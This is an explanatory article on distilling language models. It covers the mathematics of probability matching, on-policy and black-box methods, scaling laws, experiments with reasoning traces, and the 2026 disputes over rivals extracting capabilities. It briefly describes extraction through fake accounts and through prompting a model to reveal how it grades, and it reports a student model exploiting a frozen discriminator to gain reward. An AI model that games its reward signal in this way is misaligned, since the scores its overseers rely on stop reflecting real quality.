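# Training Language Models on Other Models' Outputs: Whether Distillation Is Legitimate, and What the Similar Scores of Leading Models Show

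## What distillation is and what is in dispute

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. In its simplest form, a developer sends 10,000 questions to a strong language model, stores the answers, and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. Researchers call the strong model the teacher and the weaker one the student. If the training goes well, the student also gets better at other questions. Developers routinely distill their own models. Some also distill competitors' models, often against the competitors' terms. In 2026 that practice led to public accusations between companies and to proposals for new law in Washington.

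Ten thousand questions is a small set by current standards. Stanford's Alpaca, one of the first public collections of this kind, had 52,000 prompts in 2023, and later ones such as Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3 have more than a million. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, gives these sizes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Much smaller sets can still be useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. A lot depends on which questions the developer asks and which answers it throws away.

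### Training and access

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

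Pre-training, the first of several training stages, usually takes the most computing power. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model further on far fewer examples, typically questions with the answers the developer wants. At this stage the developer uses the 10,000 stored answers in place of answers that people would otherwise have to write.

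Reinforcement learning does not need example answers. The model makes many attempts at a task, a checking procedure rewards the good ones (a correct sum, a program that passes its tests), and training makes similar attempts more likely. A stronger model can also judge which attempts to reward.

Many recent models produce a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that come before the final answer. Traces are valuable training material because a student model can imitate the steps as well as the answer. Providers often hide traces or show only a summary.

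A developer's access to a teacher model determines what they can learn about it. An application programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send text to a model on the provider's machines and get text back, while the weights stay with the provider. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it privately and see its full probabilities. Distillation is called black-box when the developer sees only the teacher's text, as API customers generally do.

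Developers compare the finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

### How the word changed its meaning

The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) traces distillation through earlier work on "model compression" and "mimicking", and credits the term "knowledge distillation" to a paper from the same year, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google. Averaging the predictions of many models gives better results than using any one of them, but running them all for every user takes too much computation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean therefore trained a single model to match the probabilities that the larger system gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. The probabilities of wrong answers are also informative. For example, a picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage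 truck, but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on a speech-recognition model from Android voice search. A single student model kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain from combining ten models. The same company owned the teacher and the student, so nobody had reason to ask about permission.

The word "distillation" took on a looser meaning with language models. In 2016 Kim and Rush trained a student on whole sequences of text that a teacher had generated, which Lambert treats as a core step towards current methods. Once commercial models wrote better answers than most people could supply in quantity, developers began to collect those answers on a large scale. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), a post on the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert notes that "distillation" now commonly means using a stronger model's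 outputs to teach a weaker one. Lambert thinks most of this is better called synthetic data, meaning training material that comes at least partly from another model. The 2015 method is not possible through a commercial API, because the API does not give customers the probabilities the method needs.

The older method is still widely used by companies that own the teacher model. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article on the AI platform Hugging Face, lists Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 among the models whose developers trained them with a large teacher of their own. Qwen3's smaller versions learned partly by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, so that the student learns from its own mistakes. Several developers now use the same technique to combine specialised models. They train one copy of a model for mathematics,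 another for programming and so on, and then distil all of them into a single student. The teachers in these cases are usually no larger than the student. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses the same model as teacher and student, but gives the teacher a hint in its prompt.

The boundary of the term "distillation" is also unclear. In *The distillation panic* (2026), Lambert describes a developer who uses a GPT model to produce an initial batch of examples, trains a small model on them to convert PDF files into clean text, runs that small model on many documents, and trains a new model from scratch on the result. Lambert leaves open whether the new model is distilled from GPT. GPT's outputs influenced some of the new model's training text, but only through an intermediate model trained to transcribe what people had written. Anyone who wants to count or forbid "distilled" models has to decide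 where in such a chain the term stops applying.

### What "legitimate" can mean

In a February 2026 post, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of "distillation attacks". The post also described distillation as "a widely used and legitimate training method". *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, also called distillation a "vital part" of creating open models "when legitimately used". The word "legitimate" covers three questions here, and answering one does not settle the others.

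One dispute is about how much a student model can gain from its teacher, and whether a developer who relies on distillation can ever take the lead. Nobody seriously doubts that a student can gain something. Bengio and colleagues hold that distillation can spread advanced capabilities quickly but cannot directly advance the state of the art, since it needs a teacher that already exists. Lambert is less sure that a student cannot surpass its teacher. Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes much of that to good internal distillation from Opus. The investor Kevin Xu, whose argument Lambert passes on, expects dependence on distillation to keep Chinese developers from learning the techniques they would need to take the lead. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that a teacher's answers are now only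 the start of a long process, and that reinforcement learning supplies a growing share of the finished model's capabilities.

Whether distillation is permitted is a separate question that depends on contracts and statutes. Providers' terms of service generally forbid customers to use a model's outputs to build a competing model, although providers rarely enforced that rule before the accusations of 2026. Breaking such a term is not automatically theft or any other crime. Sokhansanj argues that the legal risk comes mainly from how a developer gets access, for instance through false identities, and much less from the training itself.

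Another dispute is about fairness. The owner of the teacher paid for the research, computing power and human labour, and a competitor who trains on the outputs gets part of the benefit for much less. But Sokhansanj notes that the leading developers also drew on open-source software, published research and "the commons of human knowledge", and that they use their customers' data to improve their products. Common practice is also part of the argument. Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, answered that AI companies generally distil one another, and then conceded that xAI had "partly" done so.

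In the example of the 10,000 questions, the developer might own the teacher, download it under a licence that allows this kind of training, pay for API access under terms that forbid it, or open new accounts under false names after the provider has closed the first one. The stored answers and the resulting student could be identical in all four cases. If the method works in one case it works in the others, but the developer's legal position is different in each.

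Fairness also depends on more than permission. Many people would judge a university group that breaks a provider's terms to publish a free dataset differently from a rich rival that breaks the same terms to win the provider's customers. According to Lambert, for years the people who worried most about these terms were academics and builders of open models in the United States, though he knew of no action against the smaller ones.

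The parties care about wording because the questions differ. Lambert objects to "distillation attack" because it ties a standard technique to the conduct of a few companies, and would call that conduct "jailbreaking or abuse". (Jailbreaking means using prompts that get a model past its provider's restrictions.) Anthropic also has a reason for its phrase, since its complaint covers the capabilities that competitors gained as well as the fraudulent accounts. Both sides object to getting round a provider's controls, and neither objects to distillation itself. They disagree about whether a competitor does wrong by learning from outputs that an ordinary customer could also obtain.

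### Similar scores and three ways to read them

A second dispute, over what the similar scores of leading models show, has become mixed up with the first. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes the leading models as "nearly indistinguishable from one another". According to its chapter on technical performance, the top models of four companies were within 25 points of each other in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote. That spring, the best models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta also had overlapping ranges of uncertainty on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

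People explain the similar scores of leading models in three main ways. The ceiling reading is that the models are nearing a limit of capability, which leaves the leader little room to pull away. The shared-data reading is that the models learned from the same text, including each other's outputs. The common-recipe reading is that developers use similar methods, similar computing power and the same published research.

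More than one of these readings can be true at once. In a forum exchange about why chatbots resemble each other, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that large models would converge to some extent anyway, because they move towards the right answers and there are fewer right answers than wrong ones. Gwern also named training on other models' outputs as a cause. Distillation can play a part in two of the readings. A developer who trains on a rival's answers adds to the shared data, while the specialist-merging technique that many developers adopted in 2026 is part of a common recipe and doesn't require a rival's outputs.

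All three readings bear on whether distillation works, because each is a claim about how models became as good as they are. If shared outputs explain much of the clustering, then training on another model's answers can bring a developer close to the leading models, and the similar scores are some evidence that distillation is effective. If the cause is a ceiling or a common recipe, developers could have reached the same level without using each other's outputs, and the scores are little evidence of what distillation contributed.

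The scores are much less useful for judging whether a developer had permission. A developer may have broken a provider's terms thousands of times and still have a model that trails far behind, or may have tied for first place without ever querying a competitor's model. Settling that question requires account records, contracts and the training data. The scores bear on fairness only insofar as they help show how much a student model gained. The complaint about free-riding has more weight if competitors' outputs account for a large part of the student's ability than if they account for a small part. Even then, one would still have to decide whether learning from a competitor's product is wrong at all.

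## How a model learns from another model's outputs

Distillation adjusts a student model's weights so that its predictions move closer to the teacher model's. The methods differ mainly in how much of the teacher's predictions the developer can see. The mathematics is simplest when the developer can see the teacher's full probabilities, and many black-box methods are meant to approximate that case.

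### Matching probabilities

Suppose a developer asks both models for the capital of Australia. The teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02. The student gives the same cities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A real model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens, but this example uses only three answers to keep the arithmetic simple.

Each model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

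pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of answer i and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become about 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The cities stay in the same order, but the wrong ones now have nearly a third of the probability.

To train the student, the developer needs one number for the gap between the two models. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, it is

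KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x))

and for the three cities it comes to

0.90 · ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.08 · ln(0.08/0.30) + 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.10) ≈ 0.227 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Training reduces the divergence in small steps, each of which changes a logit in proportion to the difference between the two models' probabilities. Canberra's logit rises in proportion to 0.30, while Sydney's and Melbourne's fall in proportion to 0.22 and 0.08. The changes stop when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

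A student trained only on the correct label has a target of 1 for Canberra and 0 for everything else. Training pushes the probabilities of both wrong cities towards zero, so the student gets no information about which is the more natural mistake, as it would from the teacher's probabilities.

Hinton and colleagues showed with handwritten digits that a student can learn a lot from the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers. They trained a student on a teacher's probabilities but removed every picture of a 3 from its training set. The student could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for pictures of other digits, such as a 2 that looks a little like a 3. After the researchers adjusted one number to correct the student's general bias against answering 3, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

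The teacher's probabilities for wrong answers can be tiny. For one picture of a 2, it might put the chance of a 3 at one in a million and the chance of a 7 at one in a billion, and numbers that small hardly affect the divergence. Hinton and colleagues therefore raised the temperature, T, of both models during training. This also shrinks the training signal by a factor of about T², so they multiplied it by T² when they combined it with ordinary labels. Language models seem to need a higher temperature less. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) both report the best students at a temperature of 1, perhaps because the next word in a sentence is often uncertain anyway.

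### When only the text is visible

An API customer who asks for the capital of Australia sees the word "Canberra" and no probabilities, but can estimate the probabilities by asking repeatedly. If the model gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, then 100 queries will return roughly 90 Canberras, 8 Sydneys and 2 Melbournes. The count for Sydney will typically be off by two or three, and about one time in eight Melbourne will not appear at all. An answer with a probability of one in a million would take about a million queries to appear once.

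Training on the stored answers has the same goal as matching the probabilities. The standard loss is the average of −ln q(x) over the answers in the set. If the set is large, this average approximately equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the teacher. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text is therefore a noisy form of the 2015 method. Thinking Machines Lab's technical post *On-Policy Distillation* makes the same point about sampled text.

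Matching a teacher's probabilities is harder for whole sentences than for single words, because the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length. In machine translation, Kim and Rush kept only the most probable translation of each sentence that a search procedure could find with the teacher. They then trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. On average, that translation accounted for 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German to English and 2.3% for Thai to English. Keeping the best five raised the share to only 2.8% and 3.8%.

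The method worked anyway. On English to German, students that learned from whole translations did better than those that learned from the teacher's word-by-word probabilities, and on Thai to English the two did about equally well. One reason is that a student uses the same weights to answer every question instead of storing a separate distribution for each. A developer can therefore ask 100 different questions once instead of one question 100 times, and each long answer contains hundreds of the teacher's word choices. Researchers call this method sequence-level distillation. *SODA* (2026), a paper on black-box methods, treats it as the standard baseline for teachers such as GPT-5 or Claude.

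### Two directions of divergence

The KL divergence changes if the two models swap places. The version above, which weights each answer by the teacher's probability, is the forward divergence. The reverse divergence weights each answer by the student's probability:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ q(x) · ln(q(x) / p(x))

For the three cities, the reverse divergence is about 0.314. Both versions are zero for a perfect copy, so the choice between them matters only when the student cannot copy the teacher perfectly, which is normal when a small student learns from a large teacher.

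The forward divergence heavily penalises a student that gives almost no probability to something the teacher often writes, so the student learns to cover everything the teacher does, even if it has to spread its probability thinly. The reverse divergence penalises the student for writing things the teacher would almost never write, and the student can avoid that penalty by dropping some of the teacher's alternatives.

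*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a teacher distribution that has separate peaks and a student that can form only a single bell curve. Under the forward divergence, the student's curve stretches across the peaks and puts much of its probability between them, where the teacher has almost none. Under the reverse divergence, it fits one peak. Similarly, if a teacher proves a theorem by either of two routes, a small student that tries to cover both may start on one and continue with the other, which the teacher would never do. Gu and colleagues argue that a student writing free text should concentrate on what it can do correctly, and they train it with the reverse divergence.

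Many later methods also use the reverse divergence, but they lose some of the information in the teacher's probabilities for wrong answers. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the reverse divergence can be low even when the student's probabilities for the less likely answers are badly off. In the tests in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), the best divergence depended on the task, and the reverse divergence gave less varied output.

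Developers who can see only the teacher's text have less choice about which divergence to minimise. Training the student to copy that text minimises the forward divergence. Minimising the reverse divergence requires the teacher's probability for text the student wrote, which an API that returns only text does not provide.

### Why errors can grow with length

During supervised fine-tuning, the student always predicts the next token after correct text written by the teacher. In use, it continues from its own text, so if it makes a mistake the teacher never makes, it is in a situation its training did not cover.

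Imitation learning, the field that trains robots and game-playing programs to copy an expert, has long studied this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) compare two guarantees in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let n be the number of steps and ε the chance that the learner departs from the expert at a given step.

- A learner that only copies the expert's demonstrations can have an extra cost of up to n²ε.
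- A learner that the expert corrects in the situations it reaches by itself has an extra cost of at most u·n·ε, where u is the most that a single wrong step can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

If ε is 0.001 and u is 1, the limit for a 100-step answer is 10 errors under copying and 0.1 under correction. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the copying limit grows with the square of the answer's length, using the example of a learner that cannot recover from its first mistake. It would lose about 5 of 100 steps on average and about 19 of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss.

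More recent theory limits this result. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies copying with the logarithmic loss that language models use, whereas the older analysis counted mistakes. It assumes that the student can represent the teacher exactly and uses the same weights at every step. If the teacher is also deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing in the same situation, the gap between the student's performance and the teacher's grows no faster than n. If the answer as a whole earns a score between 0 and 1, the gap does not grow with length. Having the teacher correct the student cannot improve on this without further assumptions. The paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agree with the theory, but its results with generated text were less clear.

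The result assumes that the student can represent the teacher. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when it cannot, and gives distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example. The copying student's distance from the teacher can then grow in proportion to the length of the text, even though the same model could have come much closer with other weights. On this theory, plain copying should work better for a rival whose model is nearly as large as the teacher than for the maker of a model for phones.

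Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no training objective that sums a separate loss for each token can fully avoid this growth, even when an expert corrects the learner. The theory therefore does not guarantee that correction will fix the problem for a weak student, and the evidence for correction is mostly experimental.

### Letting the student write

Ross and colleagues proposed a simple correction procedure called DAgger. The expert demonstrates the task and the learner trains on the demonstrations. The learner then tries the task itself, the expert marks what it would have done at each point the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the examples collected so far. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

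Agarwal and colleagues brought the idea to language models. In their method, generalised knowledge distillation, a random draw at each training step decides where the text comes from. With probability λ the student writes an answer, and otherwise the program takes one from a stored set. The teacher reads the text and computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training then reduces the divergence D between the two models' predictions:

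loss = (1 − λ) · (average D on stored text) + λ · (average D on the student's text)

Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary distillation on fixed text, and setting it to 1 makes the training fully on-policy. A developer can combine either direction of the divergence with either source of text.

Thinking Machines Lab uses a simpler version, in which the teacher scores only the token that the student chose, with ln p − ln q. In the example of the capital, the student gets +0.41 for writing "Canberra", −1.32 for "Sydney" and −1.61 for "Melbourne". The average score over what the student writes is −0.314, the negative of the reverse divergence. The lab's post compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and learning only who won, copying to watching a grandmaster, and on-policy distillation to having a coach who grades every move.

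The post also shows a graded answer to a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student, a small Qwen model, treated the question as an arithmetic problem and did not account for the ice melting. A larger Qwen model gave its heaviest penalties to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from everything before it. An ordinary checker would have marked only the final answer as wrong, without showing the student where the mistake was.

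The method can fail in several ways. Gu and colleagues found that small students sometimes wrote repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly, and that the objective favoured very short answers. They gave the teacher a 20% weight in choosing each token and corrected for length. Another problem is that a low score doesn't indicate which token would be better. If the student gives the right token a probability near zero, it will almost never write that token and so will almost never be rewarded for it. Thinking Machines Lab therefore starts with supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text, so that the student can produce new words and steps, and then uses on-policy training.

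The teacher can be unreliable too. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite work on mathematical reasoning in which a teacher's continuations became less accurate as the student's text got longer. Strong models have rarely had to recover from an error made 500 words earlier. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the two models need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must have abilities the student did not encounter in its training. Even so, Fu, Huang and colleagues describe on-policy distillation as increasingly common and cite public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5. Qwen's developers report that it cost far less than reinforcement learning.

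### On-policy training without probabilities

Generalised knowledge distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and usually needs both models to divide text into the same tokens. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, developed a substitute for developers who see only text. They train a third model, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The discriminator gives each answer a score D, and training reduces

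−ln σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the teacher's answer gets a much higher score. Meanwhile the student trains by reinforcement learning to raise the scores of its own answers, so it improves by becoming harder to tell from the teacher.

Chi and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts and used Qwen and Llama models as students. The student and the discriminator each trained on those answers for one pass, then trained in alternation. Without the first pass, the discriminator could spot the student's answers too easily, and the results were worse. When the researchers froze the discriminator after the first pass, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 steps and produced answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than it needed to match the teacher's style. With a discriminator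 that kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps, and the students beat students trained only to copy the teacher's text.

Students that only copied shared more short word sequences with the teacher but got lower quality scores, which suggests that students pick up much of the teacher's surface wording from supervised fine-tuning. The discriminator's reward is coarser than a teacher's probabilities because it is one number for a whole answer, but the developer pays for the teacher's answers only once and can reuse them.

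In another black-box method, the teacher scores each of the student's new answers in words. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) calls this method effective but expensive, because the developer must keep querying the teacher throughout training. Song and Zheng describe two more options. The teacher can continue a text that the student began, or the developer can turn the differences between the two models' answers into a written list of criteria and reward the student for meeting them.

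In its *Issue Brief* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists training with a discriminator among the common methods of what it calls "adversarial distillation". The Forum also notes that each method it lists has benign uses, which makes misuse hard to detect.

### Grading, writing tasks and cleaning data

A teacher can also help without supplying any text for the student to imitate. In reinforcement learning, automatic checks are enough to reward correct sums and working code, but an essay or a medical explanation needs judgement. A developer can give the teacher the student's answer and a list of criteria, then use the teacher's score as the reward.

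A bare score contains much less information than a set of probabilities. If the student answers "Sydney" and the teacher returns 0 out of 10, the student learns only that this answer was bad. An explanation contains more information than a score. According to the Frontier Model Forum, people who want to extract a model's abilities ask it to explain how it grades, including how it finds errors and weighs different qualities. They also submit chains of reasoning and ask the model to criticise and improve them.

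Teacher models write tasks as well as answers. A developer can give the teacher a diagram or document and ask for a question about it, the reasoning and the solution, which together make a complete training example. These tasks are valuable for reinforcement learning because the student needs many problems that are neither trivial nor impossible for it.

The most ordinary use is cleaning data, in which a model processes a large amount of existing text to produce a small amount of good training text. Lambert, on Interconnects, describes most distillation as "rather benign" work of this kind. Many models can do it, and a developer may choose one mostly for price. The knowledge comes largely from the original documents, so a student trained on the result learns much less from the teacher than one trained on the teacher's solutions to hard problems.

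### A typical pipeline

Developers combine these methods in different ways, but many pipelines follow roughly this order:

1. Choose the prompts. They should cover the skills the student lacks, at a difficulty it can learn from. Some come from real users, some from existing collections and some from the teacher.
2. Sample the teacher's answers. For hard problems the developer may ask for several attempts at each prompt, with the reasoning trace if the provider shows it.
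3. Filter the answers. Programs check mathematical results and run code, and a grading model can score the rest. The developer also removes duplicates, refusals and answers in an unwanted style.
4. Fine-tune the student on what remains. Lambert gives the size of one such set, for the open model Olmo 3, as 20 billion tokens.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and a checker, a grader or the teacher's probabilities supply the signal.

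The steps are less mechanical than the list suggests. Lambert reports many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse because of how they interacted with the rest of its training data, so developers who have a rival's answers still need to research how to use them.

### Limits from theory

Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, ran a large controlled study of how good a distilled model can get. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. Students saw the teacher's full probabilities during pre-training. The measure was cross-entropy, the average of −ln q for the actual next token in text the model has not seen, so lower is better. A simplified form of their scaling law is

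L(student) = L(teacher) + g · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L is the cross-entropy, N is the number of the student's parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants the researchers estimated from experiments. The term in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. The factor g measures how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it rises as the teacher improves relative to what the student could reach by ordinary training.

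The strongest teacher therefore may not produce the best student. As the teacher improves, L(teacher) falls and g rises. The student improves at first, but beyond some point it gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A larger student or more training text moves that point, so a stronger teacher becomes useful. A developer with a small model might do better with a mid-level teacher than with the best model on the market.

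The study also compares distillation with ordinary pre-training. If a teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student with the same computing power, up to a limit that rises with the student's size. With enough data or computing power, ordinary pre-training catches up or does better. If the developer must train a teacher and will use it for only one student, ordinary pre-training is the better choice. When a company distills a rival's model, the teacher already exists and someone else has paid to train it.

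These results come from pre-training with full probabilities on general English text, so the exact formula should not be applied to fine-tuning a finished model on API answers. The capacity gap may still occur there, since Song and Zheng's survey cites other work in which a larger teacher produced a weaker student.

Taken literally, the formula predicts that the student's cross-entropy will be higher than the teacher's, because every term it adds is positive. Busbridge and colleagues nevertheless observed some students that did better than their teachers. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) helps explain how, using a simplified mathematical model that separates a teacher's random errors from its systematic ones. If random errors dominate, a student with the right size and settings can always learn faster from data than its teacher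 did. If systematic errors dominate, it can do so only in some cases, and it cannot if the teacher was already optimally tuned.

Suppose a teacher model, when asked for the capital of Australia, names the wrong city one time in ten. If it names a different random city each time, the student sees Canberra far more often than any other answer, and a student that does not memorise individual examples will learn to answer Canberra. If the teacher always says Sydney to people who mention the opera house, the student learns the same mistake.

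A developer can also add information that the teacher did not have. Filtering does this, because a set that contains only the teacher's verified solutions is more accurate than the teacher. Rewards from tests and combinations of several specialist teachers also add information. Song and Zheng describe experiments where students outperformed their teachers when the two were the same size or when there were several teachers, while a student much smaller than its teacher did not. The theory allows a student to surpass its teacher, but imitation alone gives it little means of doing so.

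Reinforcement learning can carry it further, and there a rival's outputs help less. Training raises the probability of each attempt in proportion to its reward, and the calculation averages over what the student itself writes:

change in weights ∝ average over the student's attempts of reward · ∇ ln q(attempt)

The last term is the direction in which the weights must move to make that attempt more likely. If the developer uses the teacher's successful attempts instead, the result is supervised fine-tuning again, and the student gets no practice with its own mistakes. In principle, the developer can correct for this by weighting each attempt by how likely the student was to write it compared with the teacher. But each weight is the product of the ratios for every token in the attempt. A ratio of 0.99 per token becomes about 0.00004 over 1,000 tokens, so a few attempts would dominate the average.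 Gu and colleagues ran into this problem when they let the teacher contribute to the student's text, and they approximated the weights using one token at a time.

Lambert points out that writing the model's own attempts at tasks takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, and that another model's text cannot replace those attempts. A developer with few chips can buy example answers, tasks and grades through an API, but has to run its own model to write the attempts.

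## What students gain in controlled experiments

In a controlled experiment on distillation, researchers fix the teacher, the training text and the student, then compare that student with one trained differently. This can show how many points a particular set of outputs added, which the scores of finished commercial models cannot. The results have changed a good deal since 2023, mainly because developers began to train students on reasoning traces as well as answers.

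The most useful experiments report the student's score before and after distillation. Several of the best-known ones leave out the earlier score, which makes it hard to say how much of the student's final ability came from the teacher.

### Style without knowledge

In early 2023, small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers seemed to be catching up with ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested that impression by training open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 300,000 to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. The researchers then compared the students with ChatGPT by having crowd workers choose between pairs of answers and by running automatic tests of knowledge and skill.

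The crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The students had learned to follow instructions and to write in ChatGPT's confident, well-organised manner, but automatic tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap in factual knowledge, coding and problem solving. On Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google's search engine, accuracy fell as the amount of imitation data rose. A plausible reason is that training a student to copy confident answers it could not have produced itself teaches it to guess.

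In one exception, a student trained only on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test became much more accurate on that test. Training on a broad collection of 100,000 answers to ordinary users' prompts gave no such benefit. A student could therefore gain knowledge in a narrow area if the developer asked the teacher model about that area in particular.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* concludes that a company with a strong pre-trained model has an advantage that rivals cannot remove by copying the model's answers. It also concludes that if two companies have equally good pre-trained models, either can cheaply reproduce the style of the other's model without paying people to write examples.

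The experiment is weak evidence of what a rival with its own frontier model would gain, since the largest student had 13 billion parameters and was far weaker than its teacher to begin with. The training text also contained finished answers but no long reasoning traces. The result about the crowd workers has held up better. If people mistake a change of manner for a gain in ability, a student's rating on a voting site such as Arena can rise more than its ability does. Tests with checkable answers are safer for measuring what distillation adds.

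### What reasoning traces added

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with fully visible reasoning traces, along with six smaller models trained on its outputs. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company collected about 800,000 examples, including R1's reasoning and answers, and trained existing Qwen and Llama models to reproduce them. Hugging Face notes that this was plain supervised fine-tuning on R1's text. Because the training did not use R1's probabilities, anyone who could read R1's traces could have used the same method.

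One of the tests was the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students in the United States. Each year's two papers have 30 questions in total, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The scores on the 2024 questions were:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Student, from Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |
| Student, from Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Student, from Llama | 8 billion | 50.4% |
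| Student, from Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Student, from Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Student, from Llama | 70 billion | 70.0% |
| Teacher, DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% |

A student with a twentieth of the teacher's parameters scored within about 7 points of it. The starting model also mattered. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored slightly below a Qwen student less than half its size, although both had the same teacher and training text.

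DeepSeek also tried to reach the same level without a teacher, by giving a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. That model scored 47.0% on the 2024 questions, while the student of the same size trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the cheaper and more effective way to improve a small model, but that progress past the current limits may still need stronger pre-trained models and more reinforcement learning. This fits the view of Bengio and colleagues that distillation spreads capabilities and cannot directly advance the frontier, but it doesn't prove that view, because all the students were much smaller than R1.

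In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 questions, with traces and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% (8 questions right) to 50.0% (15 right). With so few test questions, the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but a near doubling is unlikely to be due to luck.

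A thousand worked solutions probably taught the student a way to use mathematics it already knew, since so few examples cannot teach a model much that is new. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 traces, and its AIME score rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. They then repeated the training with traces damaged in different ways. Traces that ended in a wrong answer lowered the student's accuracy by only 3.2 points, but shuffling or deleting reasoning steps lowered it far more.

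The student in that experiment seems to have learned from long solutions to check results, notice mistakes, and go back and try another route. This helps reconcile the 2023 findings with those of 2025. In both years students mainly picked up their teacher's style. Copying the style of finished answers does little for accuracy, but a student that copies worked solutions learns a method for solving problems, which it can use if it has the necessary knowledge. Pre-trained models also improved a great deal between those years, so the early students had less knowledge to use with a better method.

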